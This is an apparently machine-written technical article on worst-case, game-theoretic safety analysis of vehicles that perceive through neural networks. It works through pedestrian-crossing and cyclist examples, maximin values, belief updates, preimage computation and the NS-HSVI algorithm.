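# Worst-case analysis of learned perception with a fully informed opponent

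## Background: a controller that sees through a neural network

Worst-case analysis of learned perception is the study of how badly a machine can perform when it perceives its surroundings only through a trained neural network and something in those surroundings works against it. The machine is typically a vehicle or a robot. Its controller, the software that picks the next action, receives only the network's output, which is sometimes wrong. The analysis models the situation as a game between the machine and an opponent with full knowledge of the world, the network and the network's mistakes. Solving the game yields a strategy for the machine and a bound on how much it can lose.

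The running example is a pedestrian crossing. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, modelled a vehicle that approaches a crossing while a pedestrian stands at the roadside. They trained a network on PIE, a collection of driving videos from Toronto. The network takes two successive positions of the pedestrian relative to the vehicle and labels the pedestrian "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The vehicle travels at 0 to 30 km/h and at each step speeds up by 3 m/s², brakes by 3 m/s² or holds its speed. The pedestrian runs towards the road or back from it at 4.5 m/s. The model counts a crash when the pedestrian is at most 0.5 m to the side of the vehicle and at most 2.5 m ahead of it.

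### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 18 km/h (5 m/s) and a pedestrian 8 m ahead is about to cross. Braking at 3 m/s² stops the vehicle in about 4.2 m, so if it brakes at once, it stops 3.8 m short of the pedestrian's line, outside the crash zone. If the network outputs "unlikely", a simple controller that treats the label as correct holds its speed for one step of 0.3 seconds, and the vehicle covers another 1.5 m. Even if every later label is right and the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it stops 2.3 m from the line, inside the zone. After two wrong labels in a row, it stops 0.8 m from the line. The harm occurs more than a second after the mistake, when the network may already be labelling the pedestrian correctly.

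Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. When the network detected the pedestrian's intention early, they could often compute a safe way of driving. From one starting point, the network detected it much later, and they could not find a way of driving that was always safe.

The usual scores for a classifier leave this out. Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right, and recall is the share of actual crossings that it catches. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.93 and a recall of 0.88 on PIE, among the best published results for predicting whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later. At that recall, the model misses about one crossing pedestrian in eight. For a model trained on PIE and a second dataset together, without the vehicle's speed as an input, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.88 and a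 recall of 0.74 on PIE. Neither pair of scores shows how far away the pedestrian was or how fast the vehicle was moving at each miss. Distance matters because a miss at 40 m may have no effect, while the miss at 8 m in the example above decides the outcome.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) quantifies the gap. In its example, a car drives along a row of 65 cells and must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian stands on the pavement beside cell 57. At each step a classifier labels what is on the pavement as a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. When a pedestrian is there, the label is "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by one cell per step. It slows down on the label "object",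 speeds up on "empty", and on "pedestrian" follows a controller that would stop it at cell 56 if the label were always correct.

A car that starts at speed 10 has barely enough road and must slow down at every step. It needs nine labels in a row that are either "pedestrian" or "object", and then "pedestrian" at the last step. The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 percent. (The paper prints 0.895 instead of the correct 0.0895.) A car limited to speed 1 can stop within a single step, so by the same reasoning it needs only one correct label at the right moment. With the same classifier, the probability of that is 10/15, or about 67 percent.

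Accuracy also counts all misclassifications equally, although their effects differ in this example. If the classifier labels a pedestrian "object", the fast car still slows down, but if it labels the pedestrian "empty", the car accelerates. Maximising recall does not solve the problem, because a classifier tuned to catch every pedestrian also stops the car beside empty pavements. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception systems, makes the general point that systems with high precision and recall can still make the misdetections that lead to severe accidents.

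### State, percept, belief and policy

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. At the crossing, it consists of the pedestrian's last two positions and the vehicle's speed. The *perception function*, computed by the trained network, maps the true state to a *percept*, such as "likely to cross", which is what the machine receives. In the model of Yan and colleagues, the network computes a probability for each label, and the perception function returns the label with the highest probability.

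This makes the perception function deterministic, so the same state always produces the same percept, right or wrong. Badithela and colleagues instead draw a fresh label at every step, so a car that waits will probably see a correct one soon. With a deterministic network, a pedestrian who stands where the network errs gets the same wrong label as long as neither the pedestrian nor the vehicle moves. An opponent who knows those places can exploit them.

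The machine need not take the percept at face value. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over true states, given its percepts and actions so far. After each step it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(s', o \mid b, a)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

where $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the machine's action, $o$ the new percept and $s'$ a candidate for the new state. Any state in which the network would have output a different percept drops to probability zero. A vehicle that receives "unlikely" can therefore still assign some probability to a pedestrian who is close and about to step out, if the network is known to output "unlikely" for some such positions, and it can brake on that ground. If another agent is present, the update also requires an assumption about how that agent acts.

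A *policy* is a rule that gives the machine's next action, possibly at random, from what it has observed. Game theorists call the same thing a strategy. To compare policies, the modeller assigns a *reward* to each state and action; at the crossing it is −200 for every step spent in the crash zone and 0 otherwise. The total is a discounted sum,

$$Y = r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \dots$$

in which the *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward once more. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless game. It also makes late crashes cheaper: with β = 0.7, one of the values that Yan and colleagues used, one step in the crash zone costs 200 if it comes immediately and about 34 if it comes five steps later. Since both the world and the policy can involve chance, what the machine maximises is the *expected* discounted reward, the average of $Y$ over all the ways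 the game could go.

If the machine faces chance but no opponent, these pieces form a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Karl Åström studied such problems in a 1965 paper on control with incomplete state estimation. Current work on games with hidden information still cites that paper, including *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026). A POMDP of the crossing would need a probability that the pedestrian steps out from each position. Its solution is the best policy if those probabilities are right, but has no guarantee if they are wrong.

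### The maximin value

A *zero-sum game* removes the need for those probabilities by replacing the pedestrian with a second player whose gain is exactly the vehicle's loss. The entries below show the vehicle's rewards for a single decision, with −200 for a crash and an invented −10 for braking when nobody crosses.

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian stays back |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle brakes** | 0 | −10 |
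| **Vehicle keeps its speed** | −200 | 0 |

If the vehicle always brakes, its worst possible reward is −10. If it always keeps its speed, the worst is −200. It can do slightly better than always braking by choosing at random. If it brakes with probability $p$, its expected reward is −200(1 − $p$) when the pedestrian crosses and −10$p$ when the pedestrian stays back. Raising $p$ improves the first reward and worsens the second, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $p$ = 20/21. Both are then about −9.52. This is the *maximin value*, the maximum over the vehicle's policies of the minimum over the pedestrian's choices. In a game with many steps, the same quantity is called the *worst-case value*. It is the best expected reward the machine can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and a policy that guarantees it is a *worst-case policy*.

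The policy in the table keeps its speed one time in 21, so it crashes in nearly 5 percent of encounters with a pedestrian who always crosses. The guarantee covers the expected reward under the chosen numbers. A designer who wants fewer crashes has to lower the table's reward for a crash or set a separate limit on crashes.

### Where the worst-case idea comes from

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of commitment does not matter in such a table. In the example, the pedestrian can hold the vehicle to −9.52, whatever the vehicle does, by crossing with probability 1/21. This is both the lowest payoff the pedestrian can hold the vehicle to and the highest the vehicle can guarantee. A machine with a worst-case policy could publish that policy in advance without losing anything. Yan and colleagues use the theorem in their proofs and state its conditions. Each side's set of options must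 be compact and convex, as the set of randomised choices over finitely many actions is, and the payoff must be continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. The equality can fail in games with a continuum of hidden states, and they restrict themselves to games in which it holds.

Rufus Isaacs extended the idea from tables to moving bodies at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In a *differential game*, two players steer continuously and differential equations govern the motion. Isaacs (1954) defined the term in *Differential Games II*, and his RAND memoranda became the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965). In one of his problems, retold in The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*, a driver tries to run down a person on foot in an empty parking lot, where the car is faster but the person can turn more tightly. The crossing example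 swaps the roles by modelling the pedestrian as the one seeking the collision. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, stresses that such problems need closed-loop strategies, which are rules that respond to the situation as it develops instead of a course fixed at the start. According to Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), these strategies guarantee performance regardless of what the adversary does.

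Control engineers took up the same calculation without a human adversary. Witsenhausen's 1966 MIT report for NASA, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems*, dealt with systems whose behaviour the designer does not fully know. In a related paper on bounded disturbances, Witsenhausen defined the guaranteed performance of a control law as its maximum cost over all possible disturbances, and looked for the law that minimizes this maximum. In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (1973), Bertsekas and Rhodes described uncertain quantities by the sets in which they must lie, without assigning probabilities. They also looked for a compact summary of past observations that is enough for choosing the next action, as the belief is in a POMDP.

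Practical algorithms for games in which only one side lacks information came later. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) presented what it describes as the first algorithm for discounted, endless pursuit games in which the evader knows the whole state and the pursuer does not. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) defines a *one-sided game* as one in which the informed player is uncertain only about the other player's next action. This asymmetry simplifies the mathematics because a fully informed opponent can reconstruct the machine's belief. If both players had private information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Yan and colleagues added the neural perception function to this kind of game.

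### What the adversary controls

A worst-case guarantee holds only against the adversary in the model, and the works above differ in what they let it touch.

The opponent may control *another agent's actions*. For example, it can make the pedestrian at the crossing step forward or back, and the network then processes the new position as it would any other. Such an opponent can exploit the network's mistakes only by moving the pedestrian to a position where the network makes one.

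The opponent may control *physical disturbances*, such as wind or a slippery road, within stated limits. If a wet surface reduces the braking deceleration from 3 to 2 m/s², the vehicle from the earlier example needs 6.25 m to stop instead of 4.2 m and ends up in the crash zone, even though every label was right. *A Worst Disturbance Design Criterion in the Theory of Analytical Control Systems* (Carter, 1966) uses the worst such disturbance as a basis for designing the controller. A disturbance is mathematically similar to another agent because both change the true state within limits, and a worst-case calculation treats even wind as if someone had chosen it to do the most harm.

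The opponent may instead control *the sensor input or the percept itself*. An attacker who alters the camera image changes only what the controller receives, not the pedestrian or the road. The percept can stay at "unlikely" from 8 m away until the collision, even though the pedestrian is already running. A policy computed against the pedestrian alone has no guarantee here, because its belief update relies on the network's ordinary behaviour, which the attacker has replaced.

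Researchers have taken four approaches to the problem. Some plan against an opponent who sees everything and can exploit the mistakes of a fixed network, as in the game of Yan and colleagues. A second group lets the adversary choose what the perception module reports, within a limit on how far the report or the input may deviate from the truth. A third proves safety as a separate property, either by keeping the system inside a *safe set* of states from which the controller can always avoid harm or, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), by correcting the percepts while the system runs. A fourth measures risk by estimating how often perception errors occur and how much harm they lead to; *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls for quantifying both because standard detection metrics treat all errors equally.

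## View one: plan against an opponent who sees everything

A perception network stays fixed once training ends, so a vehicle's builder can study it for as long as necessary, but the people at a crossing are much harder to study. Yan and colleagues therefore include the trained network itself in their model and assume nothing about the pedestrian's behaviour beyond a short list of possible actions. The vehicle plans for the sequence of those actions that would be worst for it.

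The braking table above, with penalties of 200 for a crash and 10 for needless braking, shows the advantage. Suppose the builder estimates that 2 percent of pedestrians step out. Keeping speed then has an expected reward of −4 and braking has −9.8, so a planner that uses the estimate always keeps its speed. If 20 percent step out at one corner, that planner's expected reward there is −40. The worst-case policy's expected reward is −9.52 at both places. This is about 5.5 lower than the planner's where the estimate is right, but it does not depend on the estimate.

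Yan and colleagues call their model a one-sided *neuro-symbolic* partially observable stochastic game. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a neural network handles perception, while decisions depend on a few discrete symbols such as "likely to cross". The same group's earlier model, in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), has the same kind of perception but no opponent, so it is a POMDP.

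### The crossing as a game

The definition has few parts, and the crossing fills them in as follows.

| Part | Symbol | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's own state | $Loc_1$ | speed: 0, 3, 6, … 30 km/h |
| Percepts | $Per_1$ | "unlikely", "likely", "very likely" to cross |
| Environment states | $S_E$ | the pedestrian's previous and current positions, up to 20 m to the side and 10 m ahead |
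| Machine's actions | $A_1$ | accelerate at −3, 0 or +3 m/s² |
| Opponent's actions | $A_2$ | cross or go back, at 4.5 m/s |
| Perception function | $obs_1$ | the network's most probable label |
| Transitions | $\delta_1$, $\delta_E$ | the new speed and the new positions |
| Reward | $r$ | −200 for each step in the crash zone, otherwise 0 |

The general definition allows both transitions to be random, as long as each step has finitely many possible outcomes. The transitions at the crossing are not random, so once the game has started, only the players' choices affect what happens. The definition also allows the network's output to depend on the machine's own state, but at the crossing the output depends only on the two positions.

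One round runs like this:

1. The vehicle and the pedestrian choose their actions at the same moment. The vehicle knows its speed, its percepts and its own past actions. The pedestrian knows all of that, the true positions, and the label that the network will give to any position.
2. The vehicle's speed goes up or down by 3 km/h, or stays the same.
3. The current position becomes the previous one, and the new position follows from
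$$x' = x \pm 4.5\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y - v\,\Delta t - \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2,$$
where $x$ is the pedestrian's distance to the side, $y$ the distance ahead, $v$ the vehicle's speed in m/s, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the length of the step.
4. The network maps the two positions to a label, which the vehicle receives as its next percept.

A step lasts 0.3 seconds if the vehicle holds its speed. Otherwise, it lasts as long as the speed change takes. One diagram in the paper gives the speeds in m/s, but the text uses km/h. Only km/h fits the 0.3-second step, since a change of 3 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 0.28 seconds and a change of 3 m/s would take one second.

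Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 18 km/h and the pedestrian is 8 m ahead and 3 m to the side. The vehicle brakes and the pedestrian crosses. After 0.28 seconds the speed is 15 km/h, and the pedestrian is 6.7 m ahead and 1.75 m to the side. The network takes the positions (3, 8) and (1.75, 6.7) and outputs one of three labels, which is the only information the controller receives about the pedestrian. If the controller is given the initial distance ahead, $y$, it can calculate later values, because $y$ changes only with the vehicle's own driving. The distance to the side depends on the pedestrian's choices, so the controller has only the labels to track it.

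The pedestrian influences the labels by moving. Yan and colleagues computed which positions receive which label and found that the network generally outputs "unlikely" when the second position is no nearer the road than the first. A pedestrian who steps back before running out will therefore usually receive that label up to the last moment. But the pedestrian cannot change the label for a given pair of positions, because the game contains only states in which the percept matches the network's output for those positions. The game therefore excludes an attacker who alters the camera image.

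A fully informed opponent may know the vehicle's policy, but it does not see the action the vehicle is choosing in the current step or how a random draw will come out. In the braking table, a pedestrian who could see the vehicle's choice first would hold the vehicle to −10 instead of −9.52, because randomising would no longer help. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, question this convention. They note that earlier work on one-sided games assumed simultaneous moves and private actions, while in computer security one side may detect what the other does. They study a game with turns and public actions, in which a player with private information reveals some of it by acting. At the crossing, the convention matters only if the pedestrian can react to the vehicle's braking within the same 0.3 seconds. If the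 two players act at different rates, Yan and colleagues suggest running the model at the faster rate and storing the slower player's last action in the state.

### Why the opponent knows everything

Full information makes the problem easier to state. The opponent can reconstruct the vehicle's belief, so neither side has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. The vehicle needs just one probability distribution over true states, and the worst-case value depends only on that distribution.

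The same assumption makes the guarantee wider. Let $\Sigma_2$ be the set of all rules that choose the opponent's next action, possibly at random, from the full history of the game. A real pedestrian follows some rule $\tau$ that uses less, perhaps only what can be seen from the kerb. For every policy $\sigma_1$ of the vehicle and every starting belief $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_b^{\sigma_1,\tau}[Y] \;\ge\; \inf_{\sigma_2 \in \Sigma_2} \mathbb{E}_b^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}[Y].$$

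If $\sigma_1$ is a worst-case policy with error at most $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is at least $V^*(b) - \varepsilon$, where $V^*$ is the worst-case value.

To prove the inequality, let $\text{view}(h)$ be the part of a history $h$ that the pedestrian notices, and define a new rule by $\sigma_\tau(h) = \tau(\text{view}(h))$. This rule assigns an action from the same list to every full history, so it belongs to $\Sigma_2$. It also picks the same actions with the same probabilities as $\tau$, so the vehicle's expected reward is the same. The infimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member, which gives the inequality. If the pedestrian's behaviour also depends on a mood or a private coin toss, the inequality holds for each mood or toss separately, and so for the average over them.

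This proof does not depend on the pedestrian's aims. It covers someone who wants to be hit, someone who wants to get home safely, and someone looking at a phone who happens to step out at the worst possible moment. It also covers several pedestrians if the opponent in the model controls all of them. The builder can therefore use the guarantee without believing that pedestrians are hostile or that they know anything about neural networks.

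A related result in game theory covers opponents who are less informed but still hostile. In a zero-sum game, a player is better off when the other player's information gets worse, a result that *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) credits to Peski (2008). It compares the values of two games, and the players solve each one afresh. The inequality above applies to the vehicle's existing policy, so nobody needs to find out how much a particular pedestrian knows and recompute.

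The phrase "from the same list" restricts the proof, because the modelled pedestrian runs at 4.5 m/s and cannot walk. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 18 km/h and braking at every step, with a pedestrian 5 m ahead and 2 m to the side. The modelled pedestrian covers 1.25 m per braking step, so they can come to 0.75 m from the vehicle's line, but the next step takes them past it without their ever standing within the 0.5 m that counts as a crash. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.42 m per step and after four steps is 0.33 m from the line, with the vehicle 1.3 m away. This counts as a crash in the model, although the person is slower than the modelled opponent and means no harm. Adding walking speeds to the list of actions would fix this but make the game larger.

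The opponent also does not control the starting state, which the game draws from the belief $b$. The guarantee is therefore a worst case over the pedestrian's behaviour and an average over starting states. A vehicle with the wrong starting belief can do worse than $V^*(b)$.

### The belief update and the worst-case value

With an opponent in the game, the Bayesian update of the vehicle's belief has to average over the opponent's possible actions. If the vehicle took action $a_1$ and then observed $o$, which consists of its new speed and its new percept, its new belief in a state $s'$ is

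$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s,\,a_2} b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, u_2(a_2 \mid s)$$

if $s'$ would have produced the observation $o$, and 0 otherwise. Here $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ is the probability that the two actions lead from $s$ to $s'$, $u_2(a_2 \mid s)$ is the probability that the opponent takes action $a_2$ in state $s$, and $N$ is the total probability of observing $o$. With a continuum of states, an integral replaces the sum over $s$.

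The vehicle has to assume some $u_2$, and its choice affects what it infers about the pedestrian's position. Suppose it considers two positions equally probable and then receives the label "unlikely". From the first position, crossing produces "likely" and going back produces "unlikely". From the second, both actions produce "unlikely". If the vehicle assumes that the pedestrian always crosses, it rules out the first position. If it assumes that both actions are equally probable, the first position has a probability of 1/3. If it assumes that the pedestrian always goes back, the probability stays at 1/2.

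A pedestrian who behaves differently from the assumption can therefore make the vehicle's belief inaccurate, which seems to threaten a guarantee against every opponent. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) deals with this in two ways. The vehicle assumes that all of the opponent's actions are equally probable, so the true state never drops out of the belief. Its policy also tracks a minimum expected reward for each state that may be the true one, and chooses its next action to preserve all of these minimums. The guarantee rests on the minimums and holds whatever the opponent does.

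To define the worst-case value itself, Yan and colleagues use the *minimax operator* $T$. It takes any function $V$ that assigns a number to each belief and returns a new one:

$$[TV](b) = \max_{u_1} \min_{u_2} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{b,u_1,u_2}[r] + \beta \sum_{a_1,\,o} P(a_1,o \mid b,u_1,u_2)\; V\big(b^{a_1,u_2,o}\big) \Big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the current step. The second is the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the vehicle's actions and observations, with $b^{a_1,u_2,o}$ as the updated belief. The vehicle picks a single distribution $u_1$ over its actions because it cannot tell the states in its belief apart, while the opponent sees the state and can pick a separate distribution for each one. Each application of $T$ therefore requires solving a small game like the braking table. *Strategy Synthesis for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural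 Perception Mechanisms* (Kwiatkowska, 2024) identifies this step as the main addition to the model without an opponent.

Applying $T$ to two different functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most β times its original size. So exactly one function satisfies $TV = V$, and Yan and colleagues prove that it is the worst-case value $V^*$.

Their proof assumes that the most the vehicle can secure equals the least the opponent can hold it to. A short argument shows that this is true for beliefs that put all their weight on finitely many states, the kind Yan and colleagues compute with. If the game is cut off after $t$ steps, it has finitely many starting states, actions and random outcomes, so the two quantities are equal by von Neumann's theorem. In the full game, the rewards after step $t$ can separate them by at most $\beta^t(U-L)$, where $U$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest possible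 totals, and this bound shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The inequality for weaker opponents does not need the assumption, because it concerns the infimum for one fixed policy.

The worst-case value is also *convex* in the belief: at a mixture of two beliefs it is never higher than the same mixture of the two values. Again the reason is the opponent's full information. Fix a policy $\sigma_1$. The opponent knows the true starting state and can choose the most damaging response to each one separately, so the policy's guaranteed reward is

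$$V_{\sigma_1}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, \inf_{\sigma_2} \mathbb{E}_s^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}[Y].$$

This is an average with weights $b(s)$, so it is linear in $b$. The worst-case value is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex. If the opponent did not know the state, the infimum would have to stay outside the sum, because the opponent would need one response for all the states it could not distinguish.

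Yan and colleagues use this to bound the damage from a wrong starting belief. Moving 1 percent of the probability from some states to others changes the worst-case value by at most 1 percent of $U-L$. At the crossing with β = 0.7, the lowest total, $L$, comes from crashing at every step and is −200/0.3 ≈ −667. The highest total, $U$, is 0, so misplacing 1 percent of the probability changes the value by at most 6.7.

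### The part of the risk that comes from perception

A bad worst-case value may have little to do with the network. At 27 km/h the vehicle needs about 9.4 m to stop. If the pedestrian is 10 m ahead, the crash zone begins 7.5 m ahead, so the vehicle cannot stop before it even with perfect perception. One can measure the network's contribution by solving the game again with perfect perception and comparing the two values.

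A cyclist is at position L or R with equal chance and then swerves left or right. At L a swerve to the right hits the vehicle, and at R a swerve to the left does. The vehicle can go on at no cost, slow down at a cost of 60 and never be hit, or dodge for one side at a cost of 20. A dodge prevents a hit only if the cyclist really is on that side. A hit costs 100. The vehicle's costs are:

| | At L, swerves right | At L, swerves left | At R, swerves left | At R, swerves right |
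|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Slow** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Dodge for L** | 20 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| **Dodge for R** | 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the network separates L from R, the percept tells the vehicle which side the cyclist is on. The dodge for that side gives a loss of 20 whichever way the cyclist swerves. This is the lowest worst-case loss available, because if the cyclist swerves the way that causes a collision, the loss is 100 for going on, 60 for slowing and 120 for the wrong dodge.

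If the network merges L and R, the vehicle receives the same percept in both positions, so its belief stays at one half each. A cyclist who knows the position always makes the swerve that hits. The cost is then 100 for going on, 60 for slowing, and (20 + 120)/2 = 70 on average for either dodge. No mixture of these has an average cost below 60, and the cost of slowing is 60 whatever the cyclist does, so the worst-case cost is 60.

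**A merging network and a cyclist who does not know the position.** This cyclist swerves right with the same probability $q$ at L and at R. If the vehicle goes on, it is hit half the time whatever $q$ is, for an average loss of 50. Dodging for L gives a loss of 20 plus 100 times the chance that the cyclist is at R and swerves left, or 70 − 50$q$. Dodging for R gives 20 + 50$q$. If the vehicle tosses a fair coin between the dodges, its average loss is 45 for every $q$. If the cyclist chooses $q$ = 1/2, both dodges give 45, going on gives 50 and slowing gives 60, so the vehicle cannot reduce its worst-case loss below 45.

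The guarantee of 60 also holds against this less informed cyclist, as the inequality implies. But a vehicle that knew the cyclist was less informed could do 15 better by dodging at random instead of slowing down.

The games with costs 60 and 20 have the same positions, actions, costs and opponent. They differ only in the perception function, so the difference of 40 is the part of the risk that comes from perception. The other 20 is what a hostile cyclist costs a vehicle that can see perfectly. In general, for a starting belief $b$, the part due to perception is

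$$V^*_{\text{perfect}}(b) - V^*_{\text{network}}(b).$$

This difference is never negative. A vehicle with perfect sight can compute the label that the network would have produced and follow the policy designed for the network, so it can do at least as well as a vehicle that relies on the network. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) proves that in zero-sum games generally, additional information never has negative value for the player who receives it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends the result to teams of decision makers, which would cover a convoy of vehicles. The 2020 result also means that a vehicle with sensors that the model leaves out has a worst-case value at least as good as the computed one.

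The same 40 also follows from convexity. If the vehicle believes that the cyclist is at L with probability $p$, its worst-case reward is minus the smallest of 60, 120 − 100$p$ and 20 + 100$p$. This function is convex in $p$, with a value of −20 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and −60 when $p$ is 1/2. A network that separates the positions moves $p$ to 0 or 1 before the vehicle acts, so the reward averages −20. If the network merges them, $p$ stays at 1/2 and the reward is 40 lower.

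The worst-case cost depends on how much information the percept carries, and a percept can carry information without being correct. A network that outputs "R" whenever the cyclist is at L, and "L" whenever the cyclist is at R, has zero accuracy. Its worst-case cost is still 20, because the vehicle's belief update accounts for the network's actual behavior and so treats "R" as evidence of L and "L" as evidence of R. A network that always outputs "L" is right half the time, but its worst-case cost is 60. This difference of 40 also depends on the vehicle's other options. If slowing down cost 30, the merging network would raise the worst-case cost only from 20 to 30.

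Most networks lie between the two extremes. Suppose a network always labels L correctly but mislabels a fraction $e$ of the positions at R as L. If chance alone decides where the cyclist is, a vehicle that dodges for the labelled side has an average loss of 20 + 50$e$, the lowest it can achieve when $e$ is at most 2/3. With $e$ = 0.02, the network is right 99 percent of the time and its errors add 1 to the average loss.

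In the game at the crossing, however, the pedestrian can move before the decisive moment. If the cyclist can too, a hostile one will ride to L or to one of the mislabelled positions at R, with equal probability. The percept is then always "L", so it gives no information about which side the cyclist is on. The worst-case cost is 60 again, even though the network is 99 percent accurate on cyclists who appear at random. It stays at 60 however small the mislabelled area is, as long as the cyclist can reach it.

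## How the worst-case policy and its bounds are computed

The cyclist game has two positions and one decision, so a small table is enough to solve it. In the crossing game, the pedestrian can stand anywhere in a continuous area and there is no last step. Yan and colleagues solve such games approximately with neuro-symbolic heuristic search value iteration (NS-HSVI). The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case value and brings them closer together.

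Most of NS-HSVI comes from two earlier algorithms. The first, from Horák and colleagues' *Solving zero-sum one-sided partially observable stochastic games* (2023), handles games with finitely many states. It supplies the search procedure, the starting values of the bounds and the rule for choosing which belief to improve next. The second, the Oxford group's own method for POMDPs with neural perception, supplies the treatment of continuous states, which uses value functions that are constant on polyhedra and an update that handles a whole region at once. Combining the two took extra work because every update now involves a small game, and because the machine's next belief depends on how the opponent randomises, and the opponent can randomise in infinitely many ways.

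### Cutting the state space where the label changes

One could round all positions to a grid and use the finite method directly, but at the crossing, a 10 cm grid over the pedestrian's last two positions would have 400 million cells, before counting the vehicle's speeds. The network's decision boundaries would also run through many cells, so those cells would contain states with different labels.

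Yan and colleagues instead divide the space along the decision boundaries. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. For a fixed set of neurons with positive inputs, the network is a linear function, and the condition that one label scores highest becomes a set of linear inequalities. The preimage of each label is therefore a finite union of polyhedra.

Take an invented network that labels a pedestrian by the distance x to the side, in metres. It outputs "unlikely" when

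$$\max(x-1,\,0) - 2\max(x-3,\,0) - 1 > 0$$

and "likely" otherwise. Below 1 m the left side is −1. Between 1 m and 3 m it is x − 2, and above 3 m it is 4 − x. The preimage of "unlikely" is the interval from 2 m to 4 m. Beyond 4 m the label is "likely" again, which a test set with few distant pedestrians might not reveal but the preimage does.

The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of inputs and neurons. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 14 neurons, each neuron switches on along a line, and 14 lines divide a plane into at most 106 regions. With four inputs and 100 neurons, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 4.1 million. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

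Recent work therefore approximates the preimage. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which bounds the output of each neuron whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, for example, the upper line is ¾(z + 1), which is 0.75 too high at z = 0. Combining these lines gives linear bounds on the whole network. Wherever the lower bound on a label's lead over the others is positive, the network certainly outputs that label, and these states form an under-approximation of the preimage. The upper bound gives an over-approximation in the same way. PREMAP2 then picks one of these neurons and treats its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so its error disappears. The approximation is valid whenever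 the program stops. PREMAP2 uses random samples to tighten the linear bounds, choose the next case and estimate how much of the preimage the approximation covers.

The earlier version, PREMAP, was limited to fully connected networks of moderate dimension. Björklund and colleagues extend it to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in cases where a sticker or a patch of sunlight covers part of the picture. They report that their version runs at least ten times faster on control tasks and completes about three times as many runs within the time limit on the harder patch problems. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) reports that methods whose bounds hold with certainty still have scaling limits, and instead uses bounds that hold with a stated probability.

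An approximate preimage leaves a band of states whose label is undetermined. A modeller can get a valid lower bound by letting the opponent choose the label inside that band. The opponent could always choose the label that the real network outputs, so this extra freedom cannot raise the machine's guarantee. But the upper bound no longer applies to the original game. A probabilistic preimage is harder to handle because it may assign the wrong label to a small set of states without showing where they are, and the opponent needs to reach only one of them.

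### Value functions with finitely many pieces

The lower bound consists of a collection Γ of *α-functions*. Each α-function assigns to every state a reward that the machine can guarantee from there, and it is constant on each of finitely many polyhedra. In the cyclist game, the α-function for slowing down is −60 at both L and R, and the one for dodging for L is −20 at L and −120 at R.

Yan and colleagues represent a belief by *particles*, which are possible states $s_i$ with weights $\kappa_i$ that add up to 1. The lower bound at a belief is the best weighted average among the stored functions:

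$$V_{lb}(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_i \kappa_i\, \alpha(s_i).$$

If the cyclist is at L with probability 0.8, slowing down gives −60 and dodging for L gives 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−120) = −40, so the lower bound is −40.

For this to work over many steps, the minimax operator T must turn piecewise constant functions into piecewise constant functions. Yan and colleagues prove that it does if every division of the state space has a finer division in which all states of a piece have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each of the original pieces. The crossing satisfies this condition because each pair of actions shifts the pedestrian by a fixed amount and the reward changes only at the edge of the crash zone.

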